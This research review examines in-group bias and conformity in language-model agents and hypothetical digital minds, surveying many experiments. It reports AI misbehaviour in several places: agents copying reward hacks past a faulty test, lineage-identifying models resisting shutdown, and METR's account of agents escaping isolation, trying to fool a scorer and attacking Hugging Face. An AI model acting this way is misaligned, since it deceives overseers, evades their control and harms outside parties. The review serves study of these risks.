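| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Agent's group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
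| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After a history of even splits, none of the 18 models favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points. After a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other group, all 18 favoured the outsider. This is hard to explain as models repeating Tajfel's results, since they would then favour their own group.

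In the last column, each group generally favours its own members, but the agent's fellow member has always been stingy to it and the outsider has always been generous. The four smallest OpenAI models still gave more to the fellow member. The other 11 models gave more to the outsider, so their giving depended more on how the recipient had treated them than on group membership.

In live play, gpt-6-astra, the newest OpenAI model Chen tested, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. An auditor who saw only those replies would have called it impartial. It always opened with an even split, so its log never contained any favouritism to copy. After a partisan script, however, it favoured its group by 5.6 points. It stayed almost neutral, at 0.2 points, when Chen showed it only its own past choices from the script, but favoured its group by 5.0 when it saw only the other agents' choices. Claude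 Sonnet 5.5 was similar.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also even-handed in live play, and it mostly stayed that way after the partisan script, favouring its group by only 0.8 points. When its group was generous to outsiders, however, it followed that example by 3.2 points. Chen did not test why, but Anthropic's training may have made the model reluctant to favour its own side.

These differences could matter when models from several companies work together. An astra agent that joined a team of partisan agents might well become partisan too, while Opus 5.5 would probably resist. A test in which every agent runs on the same model would not reveal this.

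### A bias of their own, or conformity

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have seen in their group and have no lasting attachment to the group. The scripted histories strongly support this. The theory also correctly predicted that an agent betrayed by members of its own group would respond better to a public reprimand from the rest of the group than to an apology.

The label effect can explain how favouritism starts, but conformity cannot, because agents have nothing to conform to in the first round. Agents running on gpt-5.6-terra had a label effect of 9.57 points in the costless task and 2.25 in the costly one, so they would tend to take sides from the beginning, and each partisan round would give them more favouritism to copy. Agents running on gpt-6-astra treat both groups equally from the start and continue to do so. A modest bias in the model combined with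 a strong tendency to conform can divide a society more deeply than either would alone.

Some of the apparent conformity might also be reciprocity. An agent's fellow members have been generous to it if the group favours itself and stingy if the group favours outsiders, so an agent that simply repaid good treatment could behave much as Chen's did. But reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation. When Chen showed agents only a log of their own past choices, and not how anyone had treated them, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points. They seem to have been continuing the pattern shown in the log.

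The size of the history effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Chen rewrote the prompt in four ways, and a plain-prose version reduced the effect in gpt-4.1-mini from 3.77 points to −0.10, so that model is a poor one to rely on for this finding. Nine stronger models kept a history effect of more than two points under every wording. The label effect stayed small in all models when giving had a cost.

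Models may also recognise a famous experiment and behave as its subjects are supposed to. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often go along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open model gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time when Bose told it that it was in a replication of Asch's study, and never did so without that information. Chen's agents, by contrast, conformed when deciding how to share out points, a question with no correct answer.

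Bose also ran a version of Tajfel's experiment. With no assigned character, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between groups in 10% to 24% of trials. When it did divide them and could identify the study, it favored its own group by roughly 22% of the points if the groups were named after Klee and Kandinsky, and by about 14% if the names were nonsense. Refusals were more common in some conditions than others, so comparing these figures is not very reliable.

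Tests on single agents cannot show whether a bias will divide a population. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Agreement builds trust, disagreement erodes it, and an agent moves away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Some agents have a bias that makes them overestimate their agreement with their own group and underestimate their agreement with the other.

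Even without biased agents, the population can split into two camps, but these camps are unrelated to the labels. If the bias is strong and common enough, the camps match the labels. If it is very strong, agents trust their own group whatever its members think. Caticha and colleagues compared their equations with a language model and found that its trust moved in the predicted direction 86% of the time. They did not simulate a society of language models, so the population results remain theoretical.

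### Agents that play a character

Agents in real use usually have more detailed identities than a label like Kappa or Blue. Other agents may see which model an agent runs on, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests this cue. Developers also often assign a persona, a short description of a character for the model to play.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether agents are more likely to believe others who resemble them. An agent with a persona answered a multiple-choice question, then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. When both peers were wrong, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer more often than the other's on a set of difficult academic questions. The difference was 4 percentage points when the two peers were about equally similar to the agent, and 21 points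 when one was nearly identical to it and the other was completely unrelated.

The agents also largely ignored good advice from dissimilar peers. In the trials with the greatest contrast, GPT-4o answered 53% of questions correctly when both peers were wrong. This rose to 58% when only the dissimilar peer was right and to 87% when only the similar peer was right. When the researchers hid the peers' personas, most of the preference for the similar peer disappeared.

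The experiment shows that personas can make a team less accurate, but it cannot show that the model itself prefers its own kind. The agent is instructed to play a character, and playing it well might include agreeing with whoever thinks like that character. The agents may also have been judging expertise. In a sample prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist who values analysis and an artist who values intuition, and many people would trust the data scientist on a factual question. This is a smaller problem because it should partly cancel out across many personas, since an artist's similar peer would be somebody like an artist.

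Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, likewise found that agents conform more to others with the same persona, across several models and group sizes. The agents also trusted personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and white people, less than other personas. One would not expect this if models simply copied the most common prejudices in old text. Training meant to reduce those prejudices may have pushed some models the other way.

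### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents also copy each other when doing so breaks an explicit rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to give up and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

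When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents were less likely to copy the same cheat when it was marked as rejected, but some still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

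Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These experiments had no rival group, so they measure copying but not favouritism. Team loyalty may explain little of the copying. Lone agents cheated more often after seeing an unattributed cheat that worked, and attributing it to a teammate made no further difference. An agent may copy a cheat because it shows how to pass the test, or because the word "accepted" suggests that cheating is allowed. Claude Opus 5.5, which had largely declined to copy favouritism in Chen's experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

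The effect was strongest within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A habit of mistreating outsiders might spread the same way if a shared record marked it as successful, but nobody has tested this, and programming tests are very different from group conflict.

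### What text-trained models can show about brain-inspired minds

Many language models favour a group they were arbitrarily assigned to, even though they have no hormones, threat circuits or childhood. This behaviour, like that of the foraging robots described earlier, makes it more plausible that a brain-inspired mind with only cortex-like learning could also develop in-group bias.

We can learn much less from the models about why people are partial. Whether people take sides from instinct, habit or calculation, a model trained on text describing their behavior would learn to imitate it. The blank-slate agents of Koster and colleagues are better evidence because they had no human example to imitate.

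A brain-inspired mind might also have more at stake than a language model. A language model that keeps four points does not later spend them, so even in Chen's "costly" task it has nothing to lose outside the game. Its choices may reflect what it thinks a player would do. A mind with drives like hunger or a need for approval could lose something it wanted by helping others. It might be more selfish, or more loyal to those who had helped it, than any language model in these experiments.

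Memory is another important difference. Chen's agents knew their history only from a log in the prompt, and their model did not change as they played, so an operator could make them forget a feud by deleting the log. A brain stores experience by changing the connections between its neurons, and a mind that learned this way would carry its loyalties into every new setting. Favouritism might form more slowly in such a mind, but it would be much harder to remove.

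Chen's scripts could still help test whether a brain-inspired mind has an innate drive to favour its own group. Researchers could raise the mind without human text and let it watch its group consistently favour outsiders. If it kept favouring its own group, that would be evidence of such a drive. None of the 18 language models did this after seeing their group favour outsiders.

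## Lineage, architecture and owner as dividing lines

In most experiments so far, researchers decided who belonged to which group. Working digital minds would already differ in lineage, architecture and owner, and any of these differences could divide a population. The depth of the division would depend on whether minds can recognise their own side, whether outsiders can fake membership, and whether members want the same things.

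### Selection for self-sacrificing copies

Of the three dividing lines, lineage has the most developed theory. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people work far better when fresh than when tired or bored. A lineage could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. A lineage could also train thousands of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist both practices.

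In a competitive market, people would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of running one. A self-sacrificing lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run.

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruists lose ground inside every group to members who take help and give none. Fresh copies of one mind avoid this difficulty because they are all equally willing to make sacrifices, so none of them can exploit the rest. The copies might become less alike as they gained different experiences. Shulman's solution is to delete each copy after a limited time and start again from a saved state whose loyalties the lineage has already tested, for instance in staged situations.

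Minds would have to accept this treatment, and Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept it. A soldier may be willing to die for a country. Others believe that surviving only requires psychological continuity, so deleting a copy made last night would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

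He also applies the argument to war. Suppose one power can destroy another with a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it had new hardware, so it might attack.

In terms of the formula, Shulman gives a reason to expect a large α towards fellow copies, but no reason to expect a negative γ towards other lineages. The attacker he describes may be indifferent to the people it kills. He also suggests that rival lineages could use their trusted copies to keep the peace, by enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams in which copies from each side watch everybody.

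### Hanson's reply and his clans

In a reply titled *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that shared values make coordination easier, but doubts that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks for large groups. Values are more uniform within a team than within a nation, and within one brain than within a family. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A lineage that kept resetting all its members to one version would lose those adaptations. Making minds more devoted to the group might also make them less agile.

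Hanson argues that most of Shulman's gains don't require devotion. A copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer support itself financially. Property rights, contracts and trade would solve most other problems. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing them, and applying the same rules among copies would cost little more.

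Hanson's reply is convincing for ordinary work, because companies routinely start and stop language-model agents without first selecting them for devotion to their fellow copies. It is weaker where no court can enforce a contract, as in war. Hanson also concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better. He and Shulman therefore disagree mainly about how large and how devoted such groups would become.

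*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of emulations in which the copies of one original human form a clan. The thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages, know each other well and discriminate against rarer clans. Members trust their clan more than people trust their families or identical twins, and each clan acts as a unit in finance, law and politics. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities.

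Yet he expects most emulations to identify more with their job and team than with their clan, because their place in the clan would be secure. People would often copy whole teams together, and each new team would soon develop its own culture.

Hanson derives this forecast from standard economics and social science, without any observations of emulations. He also assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Progress in language models has made that assumption look wrong, so the clans might have to compete with minds that were not copied from humans.

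### What a copy counts as itself

Copies of a digital mind could recognise each other by a shared secret. Copying a mind also copies anything stored in it, so two copies that had never met could each prove their descent. But a thief who stole one copy would also get the secret, and a descendant with altered values would still know it. Knowing the secret is therefore poor evidence of loyalty, even though it is good evidence of ancestry.

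Identical minds can have different interests. Two selfish copies, for example, may both want the last free computer. However, Shulman points out that an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want its two copies to care about each other, provided it cared equally about both before it was copied.

Whether copies compete may depend on what each of them means by "I". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, gave five open models extra training on short dialogues about their identity. One version learned that it was its whole model family, including successors, and another that it was only the process now running. The dialogues contained no goals, preferences or value judgements. The researchers then gave the models hypothetical choices:

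| Choice | Original models | "I am my lineage" | "I am this process" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown and replacement by an identical copy | 47% | 74% | 11% |
| Accept shutdown and replacement by an unrelated model | 58% | 28% | 5% |
| Approve an extra copy of itself that brings no benefit | 15% | 42% | 24% |
| Train its successor as its own continuation | 4% | 48% | 10% |

The original models showed no preference for being replaced by their own kind, and they almost always made a more capable successor an independent system that followed the operator. The versions that identified with their lineage strongly preferred being replaced by their own kind, and about half the time they made the successor their own continuation.

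Loyalty to a lineage therefore doesn't follow automatically from being easy to copy, and a developer could create that loyalty by accident when telling a model what it is. But the evidence is multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. A model that has learned to call its lineage "I" may just be answering consistently, and nobody has tested whether it would give up anything real for a relative.

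### The agents that spoke of a collective

OpenAI's agents gave things up for each other in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test. They found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

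The agents wrote about their "peers", the "collective" and the "swarm". Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard to keep their promises. METR did not notice agents taking advantage of others' work while concentrating on their own tasks.

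The agents often sacrificed less than they appeared to, because many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have seen. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that believes it has almost nothing to lose needs only a tiny α to help its group.

About 700 of the agents also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used other AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 cited helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, harming Hugging Face was a means to an end, so the attack is not evidence of a negative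 γ.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post, suggests that agents may have picked up a group identity from each other's messages and acted on it. A reader replied that the agents may have helped others in the hope of getting help back. METR found a few explicit trades, but reciprocity explains the sacrifices poorly, because an agent that is about to end its own run cannot be helped in return. Training may instead have taught the agents to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had received such training for certain situations, but METR did not investigate this.

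Nearly all the agents shared a lineage, an owner and a problem, so the incident cannot show which of these united them. One hint that the problem mattered is that agents who teamed up with "exact duplicates" used the phrase to mean agents with the same task.

The agents also had to deal with forged marks, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted public keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that two messages came from the same sender, but not that sender's lineage or owner. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

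### Whose wrong answer a model accepts

Architecture is a looser bond than lineage, since two minds can have the same design without sharing an ancestor or a goal. They would share an interest in hardware that suits them, but they might also be each other's closest rivals for work. The available experiments concern "families" of language models, such as Llama or Qwen. Models in a family usually share a developer, a similar design and often an ancestor, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

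*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and line-length comparisons. Each model saw seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer. Without group labels, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time.

When the peers supposedly belonged to the model's own family, the figure rose to 16.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. When they supposedly belonged to another family, it fell to 6.9%, a statistically significant drop. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to peers labeled as their own family than to unlabeled peers. The own-family increase becomes significant if one small, unusually conformist model is left out, but this is weak evidence because the choice to leave it out came after seeing the results.

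The same models were also tested with arbitrary colour labels. Conformity was 16.4% when the majority shared the model's colour, the same as with a majority from its own family. It was only 4.2% when the majority had the other colour, lower than with a majority from the other family. This suggests that the models were reacting to being divided into groups, not to kinship between similar designs. The other family was always "GPT", so part of the family effect may reflect what models have learned about GPT in particular.

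Soffer and colleagues then added another peer, an ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models still adopted the wrong answer, averaged over three kinds of group: model families, colours, and AI systems versus humans.

| Majority giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
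| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In Asch's experiments on people, one ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A correct outsider, however, made the models more likely to conform when their own group was wrong. Perhaps the disagreement drew attention to the boundary between the groups. In a team that mixes models from several companies, the one agent that spots a mistake might therefore strengthen the others' belief in it.

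Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7%, and the majority's group no longer made a significant difference on average. The colour labels still had a small effect, and an ally from the model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders, reducing conformity to 3.9%.

Distrust of outsiders looks like good judgement here only because the majority was always wrong. In the persona experiments by Lei and colleagues, agents also largely ignored dissimilar peers who were right.

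When Soffer and colleagues described the mistaken peers as "safety-aligned", conformity rose to 19.6%, and when they described them as lacking that status, it fell to 6.2%. The models had no way to check the labels, so an agent could try to influence such a model just by claiming the right family or credential.

### Whether models favour their own work

Models might also recognise their relatives by their style, without a label. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, and a grader that favoured its relatives would show something like the clan nepotism that Hanson thought would undermine expert judgement.

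Some studies do find favouritism between related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one that found a family bias even after adjusting for answer quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of the 12 scores measuring how Qwen-based models judged one another showed favouritism, and one LLaVA model tended to favour its successors.

Better controls often shrink the bias. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between each description and one written by a person. The models generally preferred model-written text. But after adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, judges chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (plausible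 range −0.8 to 4.6).

The experiment would almost certainly have detected a five-point bias, but it could easily have missed a bias of two or three points. It included only one pair of models from the same company, which was too few to test for favouritism between such models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices and their own from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own choices higher scores on average. But the models that scored their own choices highest had often made choices that other judges scored highly too. After the researchers allowed for this, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average advantage for a model's own choices was 0.003 points.

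Chae and colleagues then added labels saying who had made each selection. Scores averaged about 4.9 under the label "your own selection" and 4.5 under "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Without a label, real kinship made almost no difference to the scores in this experiment.

Research has therefore not firmly established that models favour others of the same design when no label identifies them, at least when judging text. Visible labels have a clearer effect. Hiding the source of each answer should reduce the bias considerably, though a judge may still prefer the style of related models.

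### Rivalry under orders and loyalty to an owner

The owner of a digital mind can change overnight without any change in the mind itself. An owner can mark its minds by signing their messages with a secret key. If the owner keeps the key outside the minds, a stolen copy of a mind won't include it, so the signature is harder to forge than a model name. But the signature shows only who authorised a message, not what the mind that wrote it cares about.

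Two minds working for the same owner may have a common interest because of their instructions, while minds with rival owners may have opposed interests however similar they are. If two delivery firms each tell a copy of the same model to win the same customers, the copies will try to beat each other. An observer might conclude that each has a negative γ, but like opposing lawyers who are friends outside court, both may only be doing what they were asked to do.

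Changing a mind's owner can test its loyalty to the old one. Suppose that one copy of a mind works for firm A for a year while another stays in storage. Firm B then buys both and gives them the same new instructions. Each copy divides a small sum between one of A's minds and a stranger, and the split does not affect B. If only the copy that worked for A favours A's mind, its loyalty has survived the sale. If neither copy does, the earlier rivalry probably came from instructions. Lineage and architecture cannot explain a difference between the copies because they share both.

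None of the experiments described so far has moved agents between owners in this way. The untrained models in Hao and Ho's study made their successor follow the operator 96% of the time, but they may simply have been obeying whoever was in charge. OpenAI's agents all had the same owner and worked together against its wishes, so a shared owner does not guarantee loyalty to it.

Deleting the log might remove a language-model agent's old loyalties, but a brain-inspired mind could keep them for years. Firm B could restore such a mind to its state before it worked for Firm A, but it would then lose the skills it had gained there. Firm A might also have built in the loyalty deliberately. Byrnes suggests that a company could make a mind care only about approval from the company's own staff, and such a mind might still want their approval after the sale.

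### Eight minds with two designs and two owners

How much the three boundaries divide a population depends on whether they fall in the same place. Take eight minds, four of architecture X and four of architecture Y, and two firms that own four each. If one firm owns all the X minds and the other owns all the Y minds, the lines coincide. If each firm owns two of each, the lines cross evenly. The table compares one mind with the other seven:

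| What the other minds share with it | Lines coincide | Lines cross evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and owner | 3 | 1 |
| Architecture only | 0 | 2 |
| Owner only | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 |

If eight minds are split evenly between two firms and two designs, and each firm uses only one design, a mind shares neither firm nor design with four of the other seven. If each firm instead has two minds of each design, that number falls to two, and the mind shares a firm, a design or both with the other five.

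Real populations may fall between these extremes. If one firm owned three X minds and one Y mind, and the other owned one X and three Y, six of the eight minds would each differ from three others in both architecture and owner. The first firm's Y mind and the second firm's X mind would each differ in both from only one other mind, but neither would have the same architecture and owner as any other mind.

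These partial ties matter only if the minds care about them. If they care only about ownership, each sees four of the other seven as outsiders in both arrangements. The example also treats the two ties as equally strong, but in practice an owner's instructions might easily outweigh a shared design.

A lineage usually lies within one architecture, so lineage does not add a third dividing line that can cross the others freely. If each architecture in the evenly crossed population contains two lineages, and each firm owns one member of every lineage, then a mind's only fellow copy works for the rival firm. But the two already shared an architecture, so the mind still has nothing in common with two of the other minds. Lineages can divide an architecture into smaller groups, but they cannot connect minds of different architectures.

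Ownership can cut across both lineage and architecture. All three lines coincide when a company builds its own model and keeps every copy. But if it sells copies to its competitors, members of one lineage end up working for rival firms, and each firm may employ minds of several designs.

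## Digital minds and humans as opposing groups

Lineage, architecture and owner divide digital minds from one another, but a division between digital minds and humans would put them all on the same side. Suppose each of the two firms in the last example also employs four people. A mind that is loyal mainly to its employer will side with its human colleagues against the rival's digital minds, while one that cares more about being digital will side with the rival's minds against its human colleagues. Nobody seems to have given agents exactly this choice, but researchers have tested whether language models favour each other over people and whether people treat machines as outsiders.

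### Agents dividing points with humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's task for 64 agents running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one condition, the agents formed two groups of 32. In the other, all 64 belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

Each agent divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 columns in a payoff table, and it got none of those points itself. Column 7 treats the two recipients equally. Column 1 gives the most to the agent's fellow member and the least to the outsider. The researchers used three versions of the table, which differ in how much the outsider loses for each point the fellow member gains:

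| Outsider's loss per point gained | Column 7 (fellow member, outsider) | Column 1 (fellow member, outsider) | Average choice when outsiders are agents | Average choice when outsiders are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 0, 0 | 12, −21 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 12, 12 | 18, 6 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | −2, −2 | 19, −14 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was always close to 7. Agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents, and this bias grew over the course of the experiment. The bias vanished in all three versions when the outsiders were human. Agents were therefore more biased against agents with a different arbitrary label than against humans.

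Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned group bias from human text but also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which limits the bias. The norm protects humans only when the agent believes it is facing one. This result is consistent with the conformity experiments by Soffer and colleagues, in which models did not discount human majorities.

However, the agents' instructions described each one as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, an age and interests. An agent playing a human child may not have seen itself as an AI facing humans, so the role might explain some of the fairness. The experiment also used only one small model, and Chen found that even models from the same company can differ widely in how they treat outsiders.

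### Whether a biased split shows hostility

An agent can choose the harshest column every time and still care somewhat about outsiders. In the first version of the table, moving from column 7 to column 1 gives the fellow member (weight α) 12 more points and the outsider (weight γ) 21 fewer. The agent prefers column 1 if 12α is greater than 21γ, which means γ is below about 0.57α. In the second version, γ only has to be below α. The biased choice in Tajfel's table, by contrast, required a negative γ, meaning hostility toward the outsider.

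We can learn even less from the third version. Columns 1 and 13 both give the two recipients 5 points in total, with the amounts swapped, while column 7 takes 4 away from them. Even a universalist would therefore prefer columns 1 and 13 to column 7, and a slight preference for its own group could determine which of the two it chose. This may partly explain why the bias was largest in this version. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents who cared only about the total would also have avoided column 7 when both recipients were from one group.

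The agents may also have favoured those they expected to favour them in return, since, according to their instructions, each agent's final result depended on what others gave it.

Choices between two outsiders come closer to testing for hostility. In the first version of the table, picking either end would have lowered the pair's combined total by 9 points. A hostile agent that did not care about fairness would have picked an end, but the agents chose options near the middle, as they did with two members of their own group.

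### A taste for model-written text

Models might favour each other's writing without being told who wrote it, if they respond to the way a text is written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias*, with the experiment that Żatuchin later reanalysed. The five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Nobody told them who had written which, and they saw each pair in both orders.

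For products, models chose the items described by GPT-4 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The rates were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap was again large for products (66% against 29%), but it was smaller for papers and disappeared for films.

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between models' and people's preferences as bias, because a description that both prefer may simply be better. This is sensible, but the human sample was only 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. The two descriptions of an item also did not always contain the same information. For products, the models wrote from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's description, but for films they got only the title and year.

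Even if the gap is real, style may explain it. Żatuchin points out that all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time and showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing. He also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A seller who asked a model to write an advertisement would benefit from this preference as much as another model would, so it is very different from loyalty to a group.

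Labels separate the two explanations better. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which of the two versions better matched the intended style. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's version:

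| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Models liked a passage much less when they believed a model had written it, the opposite of what we would expect if they were loyal to other models. The labels affected them about two and a half times as much as they affected people. The effect remained when the researchers changed the label to "written by an award-winning AI", and it appeared again in a second study with 14 models as both writers and judges. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed people's prejudice against machine creativity. Literary style is an unusual case, and models might react differently to an AI label on a product or a business offer. Still, this is the most direct evidence here against the idea that models favour AI as a group.

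Other studies of favouritism towards AI also measure something other than group loyalty. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised models' salary estimates by about 10% when all other details stayed the same, which is a bias in favour of AI as an industry. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, told models that statements came from another model or from a person of a given nationality. All the models agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people, and the effect was especially strong in a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. So models can treat groups of humans differently, and they do not always favour people of their developer's nationality.

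A preference for model-written text could still harm people. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models screening job applications preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even when the content was similar in quality. Applicants who could not afford a good model, or did not want to use one, would lose out without any hostility towards them in the system. The five models Laurito and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on the models of 2026.

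### Whether people treat machines as outsiders

People sometimes treat a machine no worse than a human stranger. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) asked 500 Americans to guess whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a given value. The participants then allocated resources to another party that had supposedly done the same task. Half the participants believed this party was human, and half believed it was an AI.

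People in both conditions gave more to a partner whose guess matched their own. Whether the partner was a human or an AI made almost no difference (0.05 points on a scale from −12 to 12, with a plausible range of −0.5 to 0.6), although the researchers had predicted more discrimination against the AI. Participants' trust in AI didn't predict how they shared either. But each participant dealt with only one kind of partner, and people might still favour the human if they met both together.

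Machines often fare worse in games where each side can exploit the other, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds, with a new partner each time. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and people knew whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. The researchers gave the language-model agents one of three characters:

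- **Selfish agents** often promised to cooperate and then did not. People cooperated with them much less than with other humans.
- **Cooperative agents** always kept their promises. People still cooperated with them less than with humans.
- **Fair agents** balanced their own interest against the common interest and occasionally broke a promise. People cooperated with them about as much as with humans.

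The penalty for cooperative agents looks more like exploitation than hostility, since people had nothing to fear from them. The main results were the same when the researchers did not reveal what the partners were, so people seem to have responded largely to how the agents behaved. That makes this mostly a history effect. The label may still have mattered a little, because people who knew they were playing with a machine broke their promises more often than people playing with humans, even when the machine was fair.

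People can favor robots on their own team over humans on another. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023) cites an experiment in which people assigned unpleasant blasts of noise to humans on another team to spare robots on their own. The equivalent in the example of the two firms would be a worker protecting a digital colleague at a human rival's expense.

### What threat and competition change

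The presence of machines might make human groups seem more alike. In one of the six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), 323 people read an article claiming either that robots were taking over more and more jobs or that this trend was largely a myth. They then said which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another religion, they would refuse to live near. Those who read about the rise of robots rejected an average of 0.38 groups, compared with 0.59 for the others.

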